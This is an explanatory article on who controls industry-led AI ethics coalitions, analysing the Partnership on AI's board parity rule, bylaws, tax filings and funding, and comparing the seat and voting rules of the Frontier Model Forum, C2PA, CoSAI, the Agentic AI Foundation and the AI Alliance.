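# Who decides in industry-led AI ethics coalitions: votes, board seats and corporate influence at the Partnership on AI and similar bodies

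## What these coalitions are and why control over them is disputed

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is an American charitable non-profit in which AI companies work with universities, charities, advocacy groups and news organisations on guidance for responsible AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind (an AI laboratory that Google owns), IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017. Multistakeholder coalitions are standing bodies in which companies and other organisations jointly produce guidance, standards or research, and PAI is the best known in AI. Companies founded PAI and have paid for much of its work, and people have argued since its first year about who really runs it.

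The founders of the Partnership on AI gave more than one reason for creating it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that the companies wanted a forum for open discussion of AI's benefits and challenges. In their joint press release, which the American chamber of commerce in Norway reprinted as *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the founders promised to supply money and research resources, share leadership with outsiders and stay out of lobbying. Amazon's representative also hoped to "improve customer trust". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the companies were at least partly trying to defuse public concern about AI.

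Six directors from outside the founding companies joined the board of the Partnership on AI (PAI) in January 2017. They came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, a scientific society for AI researchers, an economics institute, and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The existing board chose them for their expertise, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017). That board consisted of the founding companies' representatives, so the companies' own people picked the first directors who were supposed to balance them. In its announcement, reproduced by MacDailyNews (2017), PAI promised every director an equal vote.

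Membership then grew quickly. In 2018 Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had more than 50 member organisations (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). By mid-2026 it had 142, according to its *Our Partners* page. Only about 25 of the partners PAI listed with its review of 2025 are companies. The rest are mostly universities, research institutes, charities and foundations, with a few public broadcasters and United Nations agencies. Two prominent advocacy groups that joined in 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, are no longer on the list. The number of members is a poor guide to who controls PAI, because becoming a partner does not give an organisation a seat on the board.

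### What PAI produces

PAI mostly publishes documents and holds meetings. Its Synthetic Media Framework, for example, contains recommendations on consent, disclosure to audiences and harmful uses for organisations that build tools for AI-generated images, video and audio, or that make or distribute such material. Eighteen organisations that support the framework have written case studies about it. In 2025 PAI also published guidelines on collecting demographic data, guidance on involving the public in the design of AI, and a report on how developers document the effects of their models after release. Partners meet every quarter, attend workshops, and can join pilots in which they try out a recommendation and report back.

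All of this guidance is voluntary. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper by outside scholars, describes the agreements on generative AI that PAI arranged as "non-binding". Adopting PAI's recommendations is one of several ways partners can take part, alongside attending meetings and sharing expertise. PAI is a private charity and has no legal power over a company that ignores its advice. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes voluntary governance through consortia as producing "a floor that binds only the signatories". That judgement does not cover consortia that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which might achieve more.

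Partnership on AI (PAI) says on its *About Us* page that it is neither a "trade group" nor an "advocacy organization". A trade group promotes its member companies' commercial interests, usually by pressing governments for favourable rules, and nobody expects it to be neutral. PAI, however, claims to speak in the public interest. If companies controlled it, their preferences would reach governments and the press with the names of civil-rights groups attached.

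### Where a decision can happen

PAI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the law limits how much lobbying the charity may do. It has no owners, so nobody may take its surplus as profit, and its board of directors has the final say. The board typically appoints the chief executive and approves the strategy and budget. Directors owe a legal duty to the charity itself, so a Microsoft researcher on PAI's board should vote for what is good for PAI, even where Microsoft would prefer something else. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much that duty restrains directors in practice.

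Bylaws are a charity's internal rules, such as how many directors it has, who can be a director and how large a majority a motion needs to pass. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profits.

According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the board approves the overall strategy and admits new partners but does not decide the content of individual projects. The stated purpose is to stop directors from dictating findings, including findings that would hurt the founding companies' profits. A small staff runs the projects, organises the meetings and turns partners' contributions into guidance. Partners' representatives do much of the talking in working groups. In 2018 there were three working groups, with more than 120 participants, and each had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit. Today, small invitation-only steering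 committees of partners and other experts do similar work.

Suppose an advocacy group wants PAI to recommend that companies stop selling facial recognition to the police. Company engineers in the working group might get the wording weakened from "stop" to "take care when". The staff might decide that partners will never agree on the subject, and not start the project. Or the board might approve a three-year strategy that leaves it out. The advocacy group loses in all three cases, but only the third involves a formal vote by directors, and the bylaws would provide for equal board seats in every case.

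### Two views of the same seats

Defenders of PAI argue that bringing critics and companies together lets critics reach companies while a product can still change. Lyons told Congress that PAI's structure "ensures balanced governance by diverse stakeholders". She warned that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people it affects would slow progress and harm people. She also said PAI would reach its own conclusions, which partners would contribute to "but never individually dictate". That wording rules out control by one company but leaves open what several companies might do together.

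Some of the non-company members made the same case. Carol Rose, who ran the ACLU's Massachusetts branch and was one of the six new directors in 2017, welcomed "a seat at the table" in a statement for PAI's website. She wanted AI developers to see that their design choices are not neutral. According to the article Nextgov carried, she also said she would leave if PAI turned out to be toothless. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, joined so that marginalised voices would be part of AI development, Gregory explained in *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*. These arguments are about timing, because legislation usually comes after the product, whereas an advocate in a working group may reach an engineer before the design is settled.

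Another argument is that PAI has its own interest in staying credible. For *Regulating Reality* (2025), Claire Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part in PAI's work on synthetic media, and ten government policymakers who had not. One civil-society participant granted that PAI had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but saw "just enough distance" between the two, reasoning that PAI would lose its reason to exist if it did too much of industry's work for it. Leibowicz discloses that she is a PAI employee and led both of the projects she studied. Her PAI interviewees had also chosen to take part, so one would expect them to favour PAI, which makes their doubts more informative than their praise. An industry participant with experience of voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though useful for learning what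 motivates the companies that sign.

Critics think the seats mainly benefit the sponsors. Their usual charge is ethics washing, which means using ethics work to look responsible or prevent binding laws without changing conduct. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, adds that talking about AI "ethics" instead of AI "politics" can limit real debate. On this view, a coalition can do harm even if everything it publishes is sensible, because it changes which remedies people take seriously.

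Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to PAI, made this argument in most detail in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame distinguishes three legal outcomes for a controversial technology: no regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive rules that curb or ban its use. Ochigame argues that technology companies can accept either of the first two, and that large firms may even prefer moderate rules because they can more easily afford compliance specialists. In this account, voluntary principles and technical fixes for bias keep the discussion away from bans, and universities and charities make such work respectable by putting their names to it. In an internal e-mail of December 2018, one of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that their presence in PAI "practically ends up serving a legitimating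 function", and that no non-profit "has any power in PAI".

That last remark is wrong if it refers to votes. PAI had promised its non-company directors equal votes almost two years earlier, and one of those directors came from the ACLU, described in the e-mail as powerless. The colleague was objecting to a draft policy statement, so presumably meant power over what PAI writes. Lyons was describing board seats and co-chairs, so both could be right.

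The Intercept article also quotes an exchange between David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, and Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab. Siegel had suggested a self-regulatory body for search and social media companies, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Ito replied, "I don't feel civil society is well represented in the industry groups," and gave PAI as his example. Siegel answered, "Finra is not an industry group. It's just paid for by industry." Defenders and critics of PAI disagree over this distinction between paying for a body and running it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA can fine brokers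 and expel them, so control of a body with similar powers would matter much more than control of one that gives advice.

### Votes, agendas and conduct

Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: who holds the votes, who shapes the agenda, and whether companies change what they do. Non-profits could hold every board seat and still publish guidance that no company uses. It is also possible for companies to dominate the drafting and then follow the result faithfully, perhaps because they wrote terms they found acceptable. Evidence of capture, where a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry it deals with, is therefore not enough to show ethics washing, which also requires that companies' conduct stayed the same.

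Votes are the easiest of the three to check. Bylaws and charters set out the seats and the majorities required, lists of directors show who holds the seats, and the annual returns that American charities file with the tax authority name the directors and disclose income. The thing to look for in them is a formal right to decide or block. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, contrasts "symbolic consultation" with co-governance, in which affected groups can veto high-risk uses and appeal against decisions. Board documents can settle whether non-company members have rights of that kind, but not whether directors vote independently or always with their group.

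Agenda-setting, or deciding which proposals get drafted, funded and put to a decision, is harder to trace. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* lists PAI's criteria for starting a new line of work. One is that partners are committed to the work, with "funding" and "engagement" as examples, and might adopt its recommendations. This is sensible for a small charity, since a project without money or users is likely to fail. It may also give companies some leverage that is not in the bylaws, because they have the larger budgets and the products that would have to change. Finding out whether they use it requires project budgets, minutes, successive drafts and the accounts of people who were present. Those accounts need care, because insiders may want to justify having resigned or to protect a job or relationship they still have. The best evidence traces a single proposal from the group that suggested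 it through to the text PAI published.

The resignation of Access Now, a digital-rights group, shows how the third question can outweigh the other two. When it joined PAI, the group wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned in October 2020, partly because it had not seen PAI change the attitude of member companies. Reforming the board would not have answered that complaint. PAI also lists changes in its partners' practice among the outcomes it wants, so it accepts the same standard.

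Testing for such changes means looking at uptake, or how far a company follows the guidance in practice. Case studies that companies write about themselves are weak evidence of uptake, and outside checks on products and policies are better. Even solid uptake doesn't show what the company would have done if the coalition had not existed or the company had not joined. A company that began to label AI-generated images in 2024 may have been following PAI's framework, keeping a voluntary commitment that the White House obtained from large AI companies in July 2023, or preparing for the labelling rules in the European Union's AI Act. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare members with similar companies outside the coalition, before and after the guidance appeared. Some coalitions in older industries have existed long enough for researchers to try this.

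## What the Partnership on AI's rules and tax filings show

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has a parity rule that gives companies and non-profits equal numbers of directors. The board began with six from each side, according to PAI's governance summary. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had one seat. Google and DeepMind shared the sixth company seat and agreed to rotate it every year, so Google did not get a second vote by owning DeepMind.

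### What the board decides

The board approves PAI's strategy and admits new partners. A campaign group that wants to argue with Amazon inside PAI therefore needs the consent of a board on which Amazon has a seat, but only one vote. The board also sets the chief executive's pay, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, earned $337,293 from PAI that year.

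The rule that directors stay out of individual projects limits their influence if they follow it. A director from Meta, for example, could not order the staff to soften a report on social media. But the staff work under a chief executive whose salary the directors control. How much the rule limits them also depends on where strategy stops and a project begins, which PAI's summary does not define.

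In her 2018 testimony, Lyons described a larger role for partners, saying they determined what PAI did through its working groups. Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit, extending the board's parity to the groups. However, equal chairs do not guarantee equal numbers in a group, and a co-chair can steer a discussion without being able to block the resulting text. PAI's current summary describes partners only as contributors. The two accounts are consistent if partners proposed and drafted work within limits the directors had set. The published rules give partners no vote on PAI's programme, though someone who heard only the testimony might have expected them to have one.

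Partners do not appear to elect the directors either. According to PAI's announcements, the board fills its own vacancies with help from a nominations committee. So if the other charities in PAI think a director from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has become too lenient toward the companies, they cannot replace that director.

### The change to the bylaws

PAI's founding companies originally held all the board seats set aside for companies. The board ended that arrangement by amending the bylaws, as PAI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The announcement is undated but most likely from late 2021 or 2022. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was still chair, so it predates October 2023, and in 2024 PAI finished the three-year expansion that the announcement describes.

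The amendments let the board grow to 18 directors over three years, with the option of expanding further. They also opened the company seats to any for-profit business and guaranteed a balance between for-profit businesses and "public benefit entities", a category that includes public bodies and universities as well as charities.

The founding companies had held six of twelve seats, and the same six seats are a third of a full board of 18. This reduced the founders' share as a group, but it changed the position of companies in general less. Six company directors on a board of twelve needed one more vote for a majority, and nine on a board of 18 still need one more. How much the need for that extra vote protects the public depends on how directors behave.

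The founders seem to have accepted the change willingly, because they held half the seats and could have blocked it under any ordinary majority rule. This counts somewhat against the view that they treat PAI as their property, although they gave up little, since all six kept their places.

### Who holds the seats

The most recent full roster is on Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, in a version from before August 2025. It lists 18 directors, and sorting them by employer gives nine on each side:

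| Companies | Others |
|---|---|
| Amazon | ACLU |
| Apple | AI Collaborative |
| Capital One | BBC |
| DeepMind | Brookings Institution |
| IBM | Brown University |
| Intel | Ford Foundation |
| Meta | University of Pretoria |
| Microsoft | University of Washington |
| OpenAI | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |

The BBC belongs on the right because it is a public corporation. OpenAI is harder to classify. When its employee Dario Amodei joined the first full board in January 2017, he took one of the six non-profit seats, and Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) described OpenAI as a non-profit research company. By the time of the later roster, OpenAI was selling one of the world's most popular AI products, and the two sides have equal numbers only if its director counts as a company director. The parity rule therefore depends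 on PAI's judgement about which side an organisation belongs on, and that can change over time.

Six of the nine company seats belonged to the founders. PAI's announcements can be combined with the directors' names that ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* extracts from the tax returns for 2017 to 2024. Together they show who has sat for each founding company:

| Founding company | Directors, in order |
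|---|---|
| Amazon | Ralf Herbrich, Prem Natarajan, Rohit Prasad |
| Apple | Tom Gruber, Jerremy Holland |
| Facebook (now Meta) | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Joelle Pineau |
| Google and DeepMind | Mustafa Suleyman, Thore Graepel, Greg Corrado, Ben Coppin, Helen King |
| IBM | Francesca Rossi, Roslyn Docktor |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz, Natasha Crampton |

In all ten successions, the next director came from the same company as the last, counting Google and DeepMind as one. The clearest example is Natarajan, who was a director while he worked for Amazon and is not listed in the returns after 2021. Prasad, also of Amazon, was a director by 2023. Natarajan came back in 2024, this time from Capital One, when the Partnership on AI announced six new directors and described him as rejoining. This is what one would expect if his original seat belonged to Amazon rather than to him.

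Most non-corporate seats have not passed to a successor from the same organisation. The ACLU is an exception, since Esha Bhandari of the national organisation succeeded Carol Rose of its Massachusetts branch. But the MacArthur Foundation had no successor on the board after Eric Sears left, and the later roster has nobody from Berkeley, the scientific society or the economics institute that supplied directors in 2017. New organisations bring in new points of view, which was one purpose of the expansion, but the board loses continuity. A new director from IBM can ask a colleague what the board argued about five years ago, whereas a new director from a university may know nobody who was there.

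Appointments in August 2025 followed the same pattern. The Partnership on AI announced that King would join as DeepMind's Coppin left, and that Docktor, who leads IBM's technology policy, would join as IBM's Rossi left. Christina Colclough, a workers' rights campaigner who founded The Why Not Lab, also joined, and William Covington of the University of Washington finished his term.

Since then the founders' hold has become less certain. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names King and Colclough as the year's two new directors and leaves out Docktor without explanation, so IBM may no longer have a seat. In 2026 Apple's Holland ended his term as director and chair, and the Partnership on AI named no successor from Apple. Jatin Aythora of the BBC became chair. Every earlier chair came from a founding company. Horvitz of Microsoft held the post until October 2023, when the Partnership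 on AI (2023) announced that Holland would take over. A chair usually has some control over what a board discusses, so Aythora's appointment may matter more than a change in one ordinary seat.

Google and DeepMind do not seem to have rotated their seat every year. In the names ProPublica extracts from the tax filings, someone from DeepMind holds the seat in seven of the eight years, and Google's Corrado appears only in 2021. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, a roster from about that time, lists both Corrado and DeepMind's Graepel. This made little practical difference, because one parent company owned both Google and DeepMind.

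### Whether the two sides were always equal

The tax returns also allow a rough check on parity in earlier years. The 2017 return lists six directors from companies and six from elsewhere. For 2018, ProPublica's extract has the same six company directors but only three others: Rose, Sears and the economist Jason Furman. Amodei, Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley and Subbarao Kambhampati of the scientific society are missing. If the list is complete, company directors outnumbered the others two to one in the year Lyons told Congress that PAI's governance was balanced.

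The list may not be complete. Rose is missing from the 2019 extract but appears again in 2020, so the data can omit a name. An omission of three names at once is less likely, and two new non-company directors, Angela Glover Blackwell and Ayanna Howard, appear in 2019, which is consistent with PAI filling vacancies. From 2019 to 2023, the numbers of company and non-company directors differ by one each year, with the companies ahead every year except 2022. These lists include people who served for only part of a year, so a difference of one proves little. They do suggest that PAI has applied the parity rule as a target for a full board, and that the balance on a given day depends on who has recently left.

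### What "independent" means on the form

PAI told the tax authority that 17 of its 19 voting directors at the end of 2024 were independent. On this form, "independent" does not mean that a director has no ties to the companies that fund PAI.

The Internal Revenue Service counts a charity's director as independent if he or she is not a paid officer or employee of the charity, does not earn more than $10,000 a year from it as a contractor, and has no part, directly or through family, in certain reportable dealings with it. The test concerns money that directors might take out of a charity and does not cover donations from their employers. Under the form's instructions, even a director who donates can be independent, regardless of the amount. A Microsoft executive who is paid by Microsoft and takes nothing from PAI therefore counts as independent.

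Partnership on AI's tax filings have counted some company employees as independent directors. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 counts all ten voting directors as independent. ProPublica's list for that year has eleven directors, six of them from founding companies, so at least five of the ten must have worked for a founder. In 2024, only two directors were not counted as independent, so at least seven of the nine company employees on the later roster were.

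The total of 19 raises a different problem, because an odd number of directors cannot split equally between companies and others. The 2024 return names 18 people as board members or board officers. The nineteenth may be Finlay, the chief executive, whom PAI's roster of about 2021 listed among the directors. As a paid employee, she could not be independent. If she does vote, she would decide any motion that split nine company directors against the nine others. The form does not show whether she does, and PAI's governance summary does not mention a director who belongs to neither group.

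### Rules that the summary leaves out

PAI states in its 2024 tax return that it makes its governing documents available to the public "upon reasonable request". Its governance page describes the parity rule but does not reproduce the bylaws, so readers cannot use it to check several rules that could matter as much as the number of seats.

The quorum is the number of directors who must be present for a vote to count. If it were ten out of eighteen, a meeting of all nine company directors and one other would be valid, and the companies would have nine of the ten votes. This is plausible because PAI pays almost none of its directors, and a corporate policy executive can attend as part of the job, while a professor has to find the time. Requiring a quorum to include members of both groups would reduce the risk.

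The size of the majority required also affects who controls decisions. Under a simple majority, either side can win by persuading one person from the other. If strategy decisions needed two-thirds of all 18 directors, or twelve votes, either group could block them. If motions needed a separate majority in each group, known as a double majority, non-company directors would have a firm veto. PAI's summary mentions neither rule. It also doesn't explain how the board resolves a tie, so it is unknown whether the chair has a casting vote. While a founding company's employee was chair, a casting vote would have given the companies an advantage that the parity rule was meant to prevent.

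A director has reason to speak carefully if a majority can dismiss them at any time or if they need to be reappointed. PAI refers to directors finishing their terms, but the summary doesn't specify a term length or limit, and Rossi served from the founding until 2025. The summary also doesn't specify whether IBM had a right to nominate her successor or the board simply chose another IBM executive.

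The board has already rewritten the bylaws once. If it can do so again by a simple majority, nine company directors would need only one more vote to abolish the parity rule.

PAI's conflict-of-interest policy fills part of the gap. According to the 2024 return, directors must tell the board about any financial interest they have in a "transaction or arrangement" under consideration. That plainly covers a director whose firm wants to sell PAI accounting services. It is much less clear that it covers a director whose company sells facial recognition when the board is deciding whether PAI should work on the technology, because PAI is not buying anything. The policy's full text may cover such cases.

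Committee roles may also give directors influence that a count of board seats doesn't show. On the roster from before August 2025, IBM's Rossi chaired the audit committee and Brittany Smith of OpenAI chaired the development committee, a name that charities generally use for fundraising. Non-company directors held the posts of secretary and treasurer. Rose of the ACLU, a civil-liberties lawyer, chaired the nominations committee at the time of the bylaw change. That committee is probably the most valuable of these to control, since it helps pick future directors.

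### Where the money comes from

PAI had revenue of $9,023,889 in 2024, of which $8,378,072 was gifts and most of the rest was rent. Its tax return divides the gifts into amounts of $5,000,000 and $3,378,072, but the form sorts gifts by type, such as membership dues or government grants, and does not separate companies from foundations. PAI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47% was philanthropic.

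Companies thus supply slightly more than half the money and hold about half the seats. Annual shares can mislead, though, because they hide how PAI's finances have changed. ProPublica's figures, here in millions of dollars, show two phases:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
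| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The founding companies at first supported PAI with multi-year grants. In 2017 and 2018 PAI took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. It then ran deficits for five years in a row, totaling $7.3 million, and drew on its savings to cover them. At the end of 2018 its net assets would have covered almost two years of spending at the 2019 rate. At the end of 2024 they would have covered about ten months at the 2024 rate. PAI was probably better able to risk offending a sponsor in 2019 than it is now, because it had more time to find another, even though the founders had supplied nearly everything it owned then.

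The return also gives some idea of how far PAI depends on large donors. American charities of PAI's type must show broad public support. The test covers five years of income and excludes any amount a donor gave above 2% of the total. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt from this limit. PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the limit was about $701,000 per donor, or $140,000 a year. The amounts above it came to $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million that donors gave. Large donors' full share was higher, because the 45% leaves out the first $701,000 from each of them.

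PAI passed the public support test with 52%, above the minimum of one-third. But the result also means that a small number of companies, private foundations or wealthy people gave at least 45% of its gifts over five years. The public copy of the filing does not name them.

### What the conditions on gifts prevent

Each corporate partner makes a charitable contribution every year, but PAI's summary lists no such requirement for non-profits. This lets small advocacy groups take part without paying, which any serious attempt at balance needs. It also leaves most non-company partners with no money to withdraw if PAI disappoints them, so they can only resign.

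PAI treats its "primary corporate funding" as general operating support, which it can spend as it chooses. Under charity law, a donor can instead restrict a gift to a stated purpose, and the charity must then spend it on that purpose. Because PAI takes companies' money only in unrestricted form, Google, for example, can't pay it for a study of search engines and expect favorable findings. This protection is useful, but a company can still put pressure on PAI by ending its yearly donations. Tax returns don't show which companies stopped giving or why.

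The restriction applies only to companies, so on paper foundations can choose the topic their money supports. In May 2026, for example, the Partnership on AI announced $500,000 from a group of philanthropic funders to advance transparency and accountability in AI. Critics who worry about money shaping PAI's agenda usually have companies in mind, but foundations may influence its choice of projects more directly, at least through the formal conditions of their gifts.

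### Microsoft's gift and the SAIGE Council

One corporate gift did have a stated purpose. On 4 December 2024 the Partnership on AI (2024) announced the SAIGE Fund, created with money from Microsoft in honour of Horvitz, who had recently left the board. PAI did not disclose the amount. The fund was meant to help form an international body of experts that would advise PAI and "inform PAI's agenda-setting and impact". Crampton, who was Microsoft's head of responsible AI and a PAI director, welcomed the gift in the same announcement. The gift seems to conflict with the general policy that corporate money comes without earmarks, unless the word "primary" in that policy allows for additional gifts on other terms.

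The SAIGE Council followed on 29 October 2025, according to the dated list in Partnership on AI's *Workstream*. The Partnership on AI (PAI) introduced it as a group of researchers who would hold PAI's work to the highest standards of "independence and rigor". The council shares the fund's name and does the job PAI set up the fund for, so the two are clearly connected. PAI's announcement of the council does not mention Microsoft's gift.

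Finlay chairs the council. Of its 13 original members, three worked for AI companies: Abigail Sellen of Microsoft, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of OpenAI, who had earlier been Facebook's director on PAI's board. Most of the others came from universities. Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* page, which by then listed Quiñonero Candela as formerly of OpenAI, describes the council's task as advising on PAI's new strategic plan and helping to write a public roadmap. The board has the power to approve strategy, so the council gives its advice while PAI's agenda is still open.

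None of this shows that Microsoft chose the members or the subjects. At a planning meeting in May 2025, 22 experts raised topics that included AI's environmental harm, the displacement of workers and AI's effect on power structures around the world. A cloud-computing company that wanted to avoid criticism would probably not have chosen these topics. The academics on the council can also speak bluntly because their salaries come from elsewhere.

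However, the council's independence is limited. It can only advise, and its chair is the chief executive whose work it is meant to keep rigorous. PAI put "Independence" in the title of the launch announcement but did not mention there that a company with a seat on PAI's board had paid to set up the council.

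## How other AI coalitions divide seats and votes

The Partnership on AI's parity rule is unusual among AI coalitions. Rival companies also work together on common problems in the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), MLCommons, the AI Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Agentic AI Foundation, but none of these six groups' membership terms reserve half the board seats for non-company members. Most of the groups tie votes to paid membership, and several let universities and charities join for free but without a vote.

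### A board of companies only

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced models. Representatives of its member firms make up its board, and the firms' fees fund it, according to the September 2026 version of its *Our mission*. It has the US tax status of a business association but says it does not lobby.

Campus Technology (2023) reported at the launch that, to join, an organisation had to develop and deploy "frontier" models, commit to safety and be willing to share research. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum calls this definition deliberately broad, and the definition does let in companies slightly behind the leader. But universities and charities almost never train such models, so the test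 in effect excludes them.

The case for a closed board is that it can keep information secret and act quickly. The Forum concentrates on dangers such as AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. If engineers at one company found a prompt that made several companies' models give instructions for growing a dangerous virus, they would want to warn their rivals that day without sending the prompt to all 142 of PAI's partners. A handful of firms with similar products can also agree on a response faster than a large and varied membership.

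This is a good argument for closed channels between security teams but a weaker one for a closed board. Directors approve strategy and budgets, which they can do without seeing the prompt. The Forum could let a few outsiders vote on its priorities and still restrict the warnings to members' technical staff. Secrecy arguably makes outside directors more useful, because nobody else could check whether the companies warn each other.

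At the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, its founders promised an outside advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The board could only have given advice. The Forum was still promising a global advisory board in September 2024, but its 2026 description of its governance does not mention one.

### Seats that come with a fee

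The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation looks after shared tools for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard contributed by Anthropic for connecting AI models to other software. On its October 2026 price list, Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one board member. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their number of employees, and can join working groups. Those prices are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Approved universities, charities and government bodies join free, without a vote or a seat.

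The founding members' control owes as much to joining first as to what they pay, because there are only eight Platinum seats and they hold them all. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, board chair Nalley (2026) of Amazon named 18 new Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. At list prices, those 18 companies together pay $3.6 million and share one seat with the other Gold members, while the eight Platinum members together pay $2.8 million and are entitled to eight seats.

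The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight directors in July 2026, all of whom worked for companies. The board has appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to review proposals for new projects. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings. Changes to the code of a project such as the Model Context Protocol are supposed to follow that project's own rules.

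Nalley defends the arrangement as neutral. He wants these technologies to develop openly and not "under the proprietary control of a few companies", and he credits the foundation with helping OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a shared standard for interactive apps. He is describing neutrality between competitors. Google has less reason to fear that Anthropic will shape the protocol to suit itself if both have a seat. A consumer group that worries about AI agents spending people's money gains much less. It can attend the working group on "agentic commerce", but it has no vote when the working group's proposals reach the board.

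Seats at C2PA cost much less, but companies need an invitation to buy one. C2PA writes the technical specification for attaching a record of origin and editing to images, video and sound. Its presentation for prospective members (C2PA, 2025) lists three levels of membership: Steering, by invitation; General, by application; and Contributor, which is open. Under C2PA's membership agreement, each Steering member appoints one person to the Steering Committee, which governs the coalition. C2PA drew up the agreement with the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives standards projects a legal structure.

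In mid-2025, C2PA's Steering members paid $27,000 a year, General members paid $5,000 and Contributors paid nothing. The Steering fee has since risen to $35,000, according to a copy of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) hosted outside C2PA's website. Steering and General members must join the Linux Foundation separately.

The Steering Committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of its active members. In November 2026 it had 11 members, according to C2PA's *Membership* page: ten companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the BBC. If all of them are active, a motion needs nine votes and any three members can block it, so the BBC would need two companies to join it. Eight of the other ten members could also vote to move the BBC down to the General level when its current term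 ends.

WITNESS, the human-rights group that joined PAI, is a General member of C2PA. If a working group fails to agree on a draft, WITNESS can vote on it, but the Steering Committee must approve the final text. PAI is a Contributor and has no vote at either stage.

There are practical reasons for giving companies the deciding votes here. The specification is useless unless camera makers and editing software write the records and social media apps display them. Working group members must also license for free any patents needed to follow the specification, unless they exclude particular patents beforehand. Companies that make these commitments will want a say in the text. But the choices can also affect people's safety. A record that identifies the person who filmed police violence may help a court but also endanger that person. WITNESS is more likely than a camera maker to raise this problem,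 but it has no vote on the final version.

CoSAI publishes guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attacks such as model theft and tampering with training data. The standards body OASIS hosts it, and its founding Premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal (OASIS Open, 2024). In August 2026, Premier sponsors paid $70,000 a year and other companies paid between $2,600 and $31,500, according to CoSAI's *Join Us* page. Universities, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies paid $1,300. Ordinary charities are not in that category, so they presumably pay by number of employees.

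CoSAI offers each member organisation a seat and one vote on its governing board, and its list of benefits includes no exception for the cheapest level. If CoSAI applies the rule as written, a university gets the same vote for $1,300 as a Premier sponsor gets for $70,000. That is a much better deal for universities than free membership without a vote. Universities would still be in the minority if more companies than universities join, because no rule balances the two groups.

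The board also controls the technical work, though outsiders can contribute text and code without paying. Boards of this kind manage the technical agenda, vote on releases and appoint the editors, according to the handbook OASIS Open publishes for its projects. In July 2026 the board's two chairs came from Google and Cisco, and the technical committee's chairs came from IBM and Anthropic, according to CoSAI.

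The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI and has more than 200 member organisations, divides its work between a charity for research and education and a trade association for advocacy, both set up in June 2025 (AI Alliance, 2025). Companies pay to join the association, which does not list its fees. Platinum members get a seat on its policy steering committee and Gold members vote for the policy committee, according to the AI Alliance's membership terms of July 2026. Silver members, small firms and the "industry-aligned non-profits" that may join at the lowest level get neither benefit.

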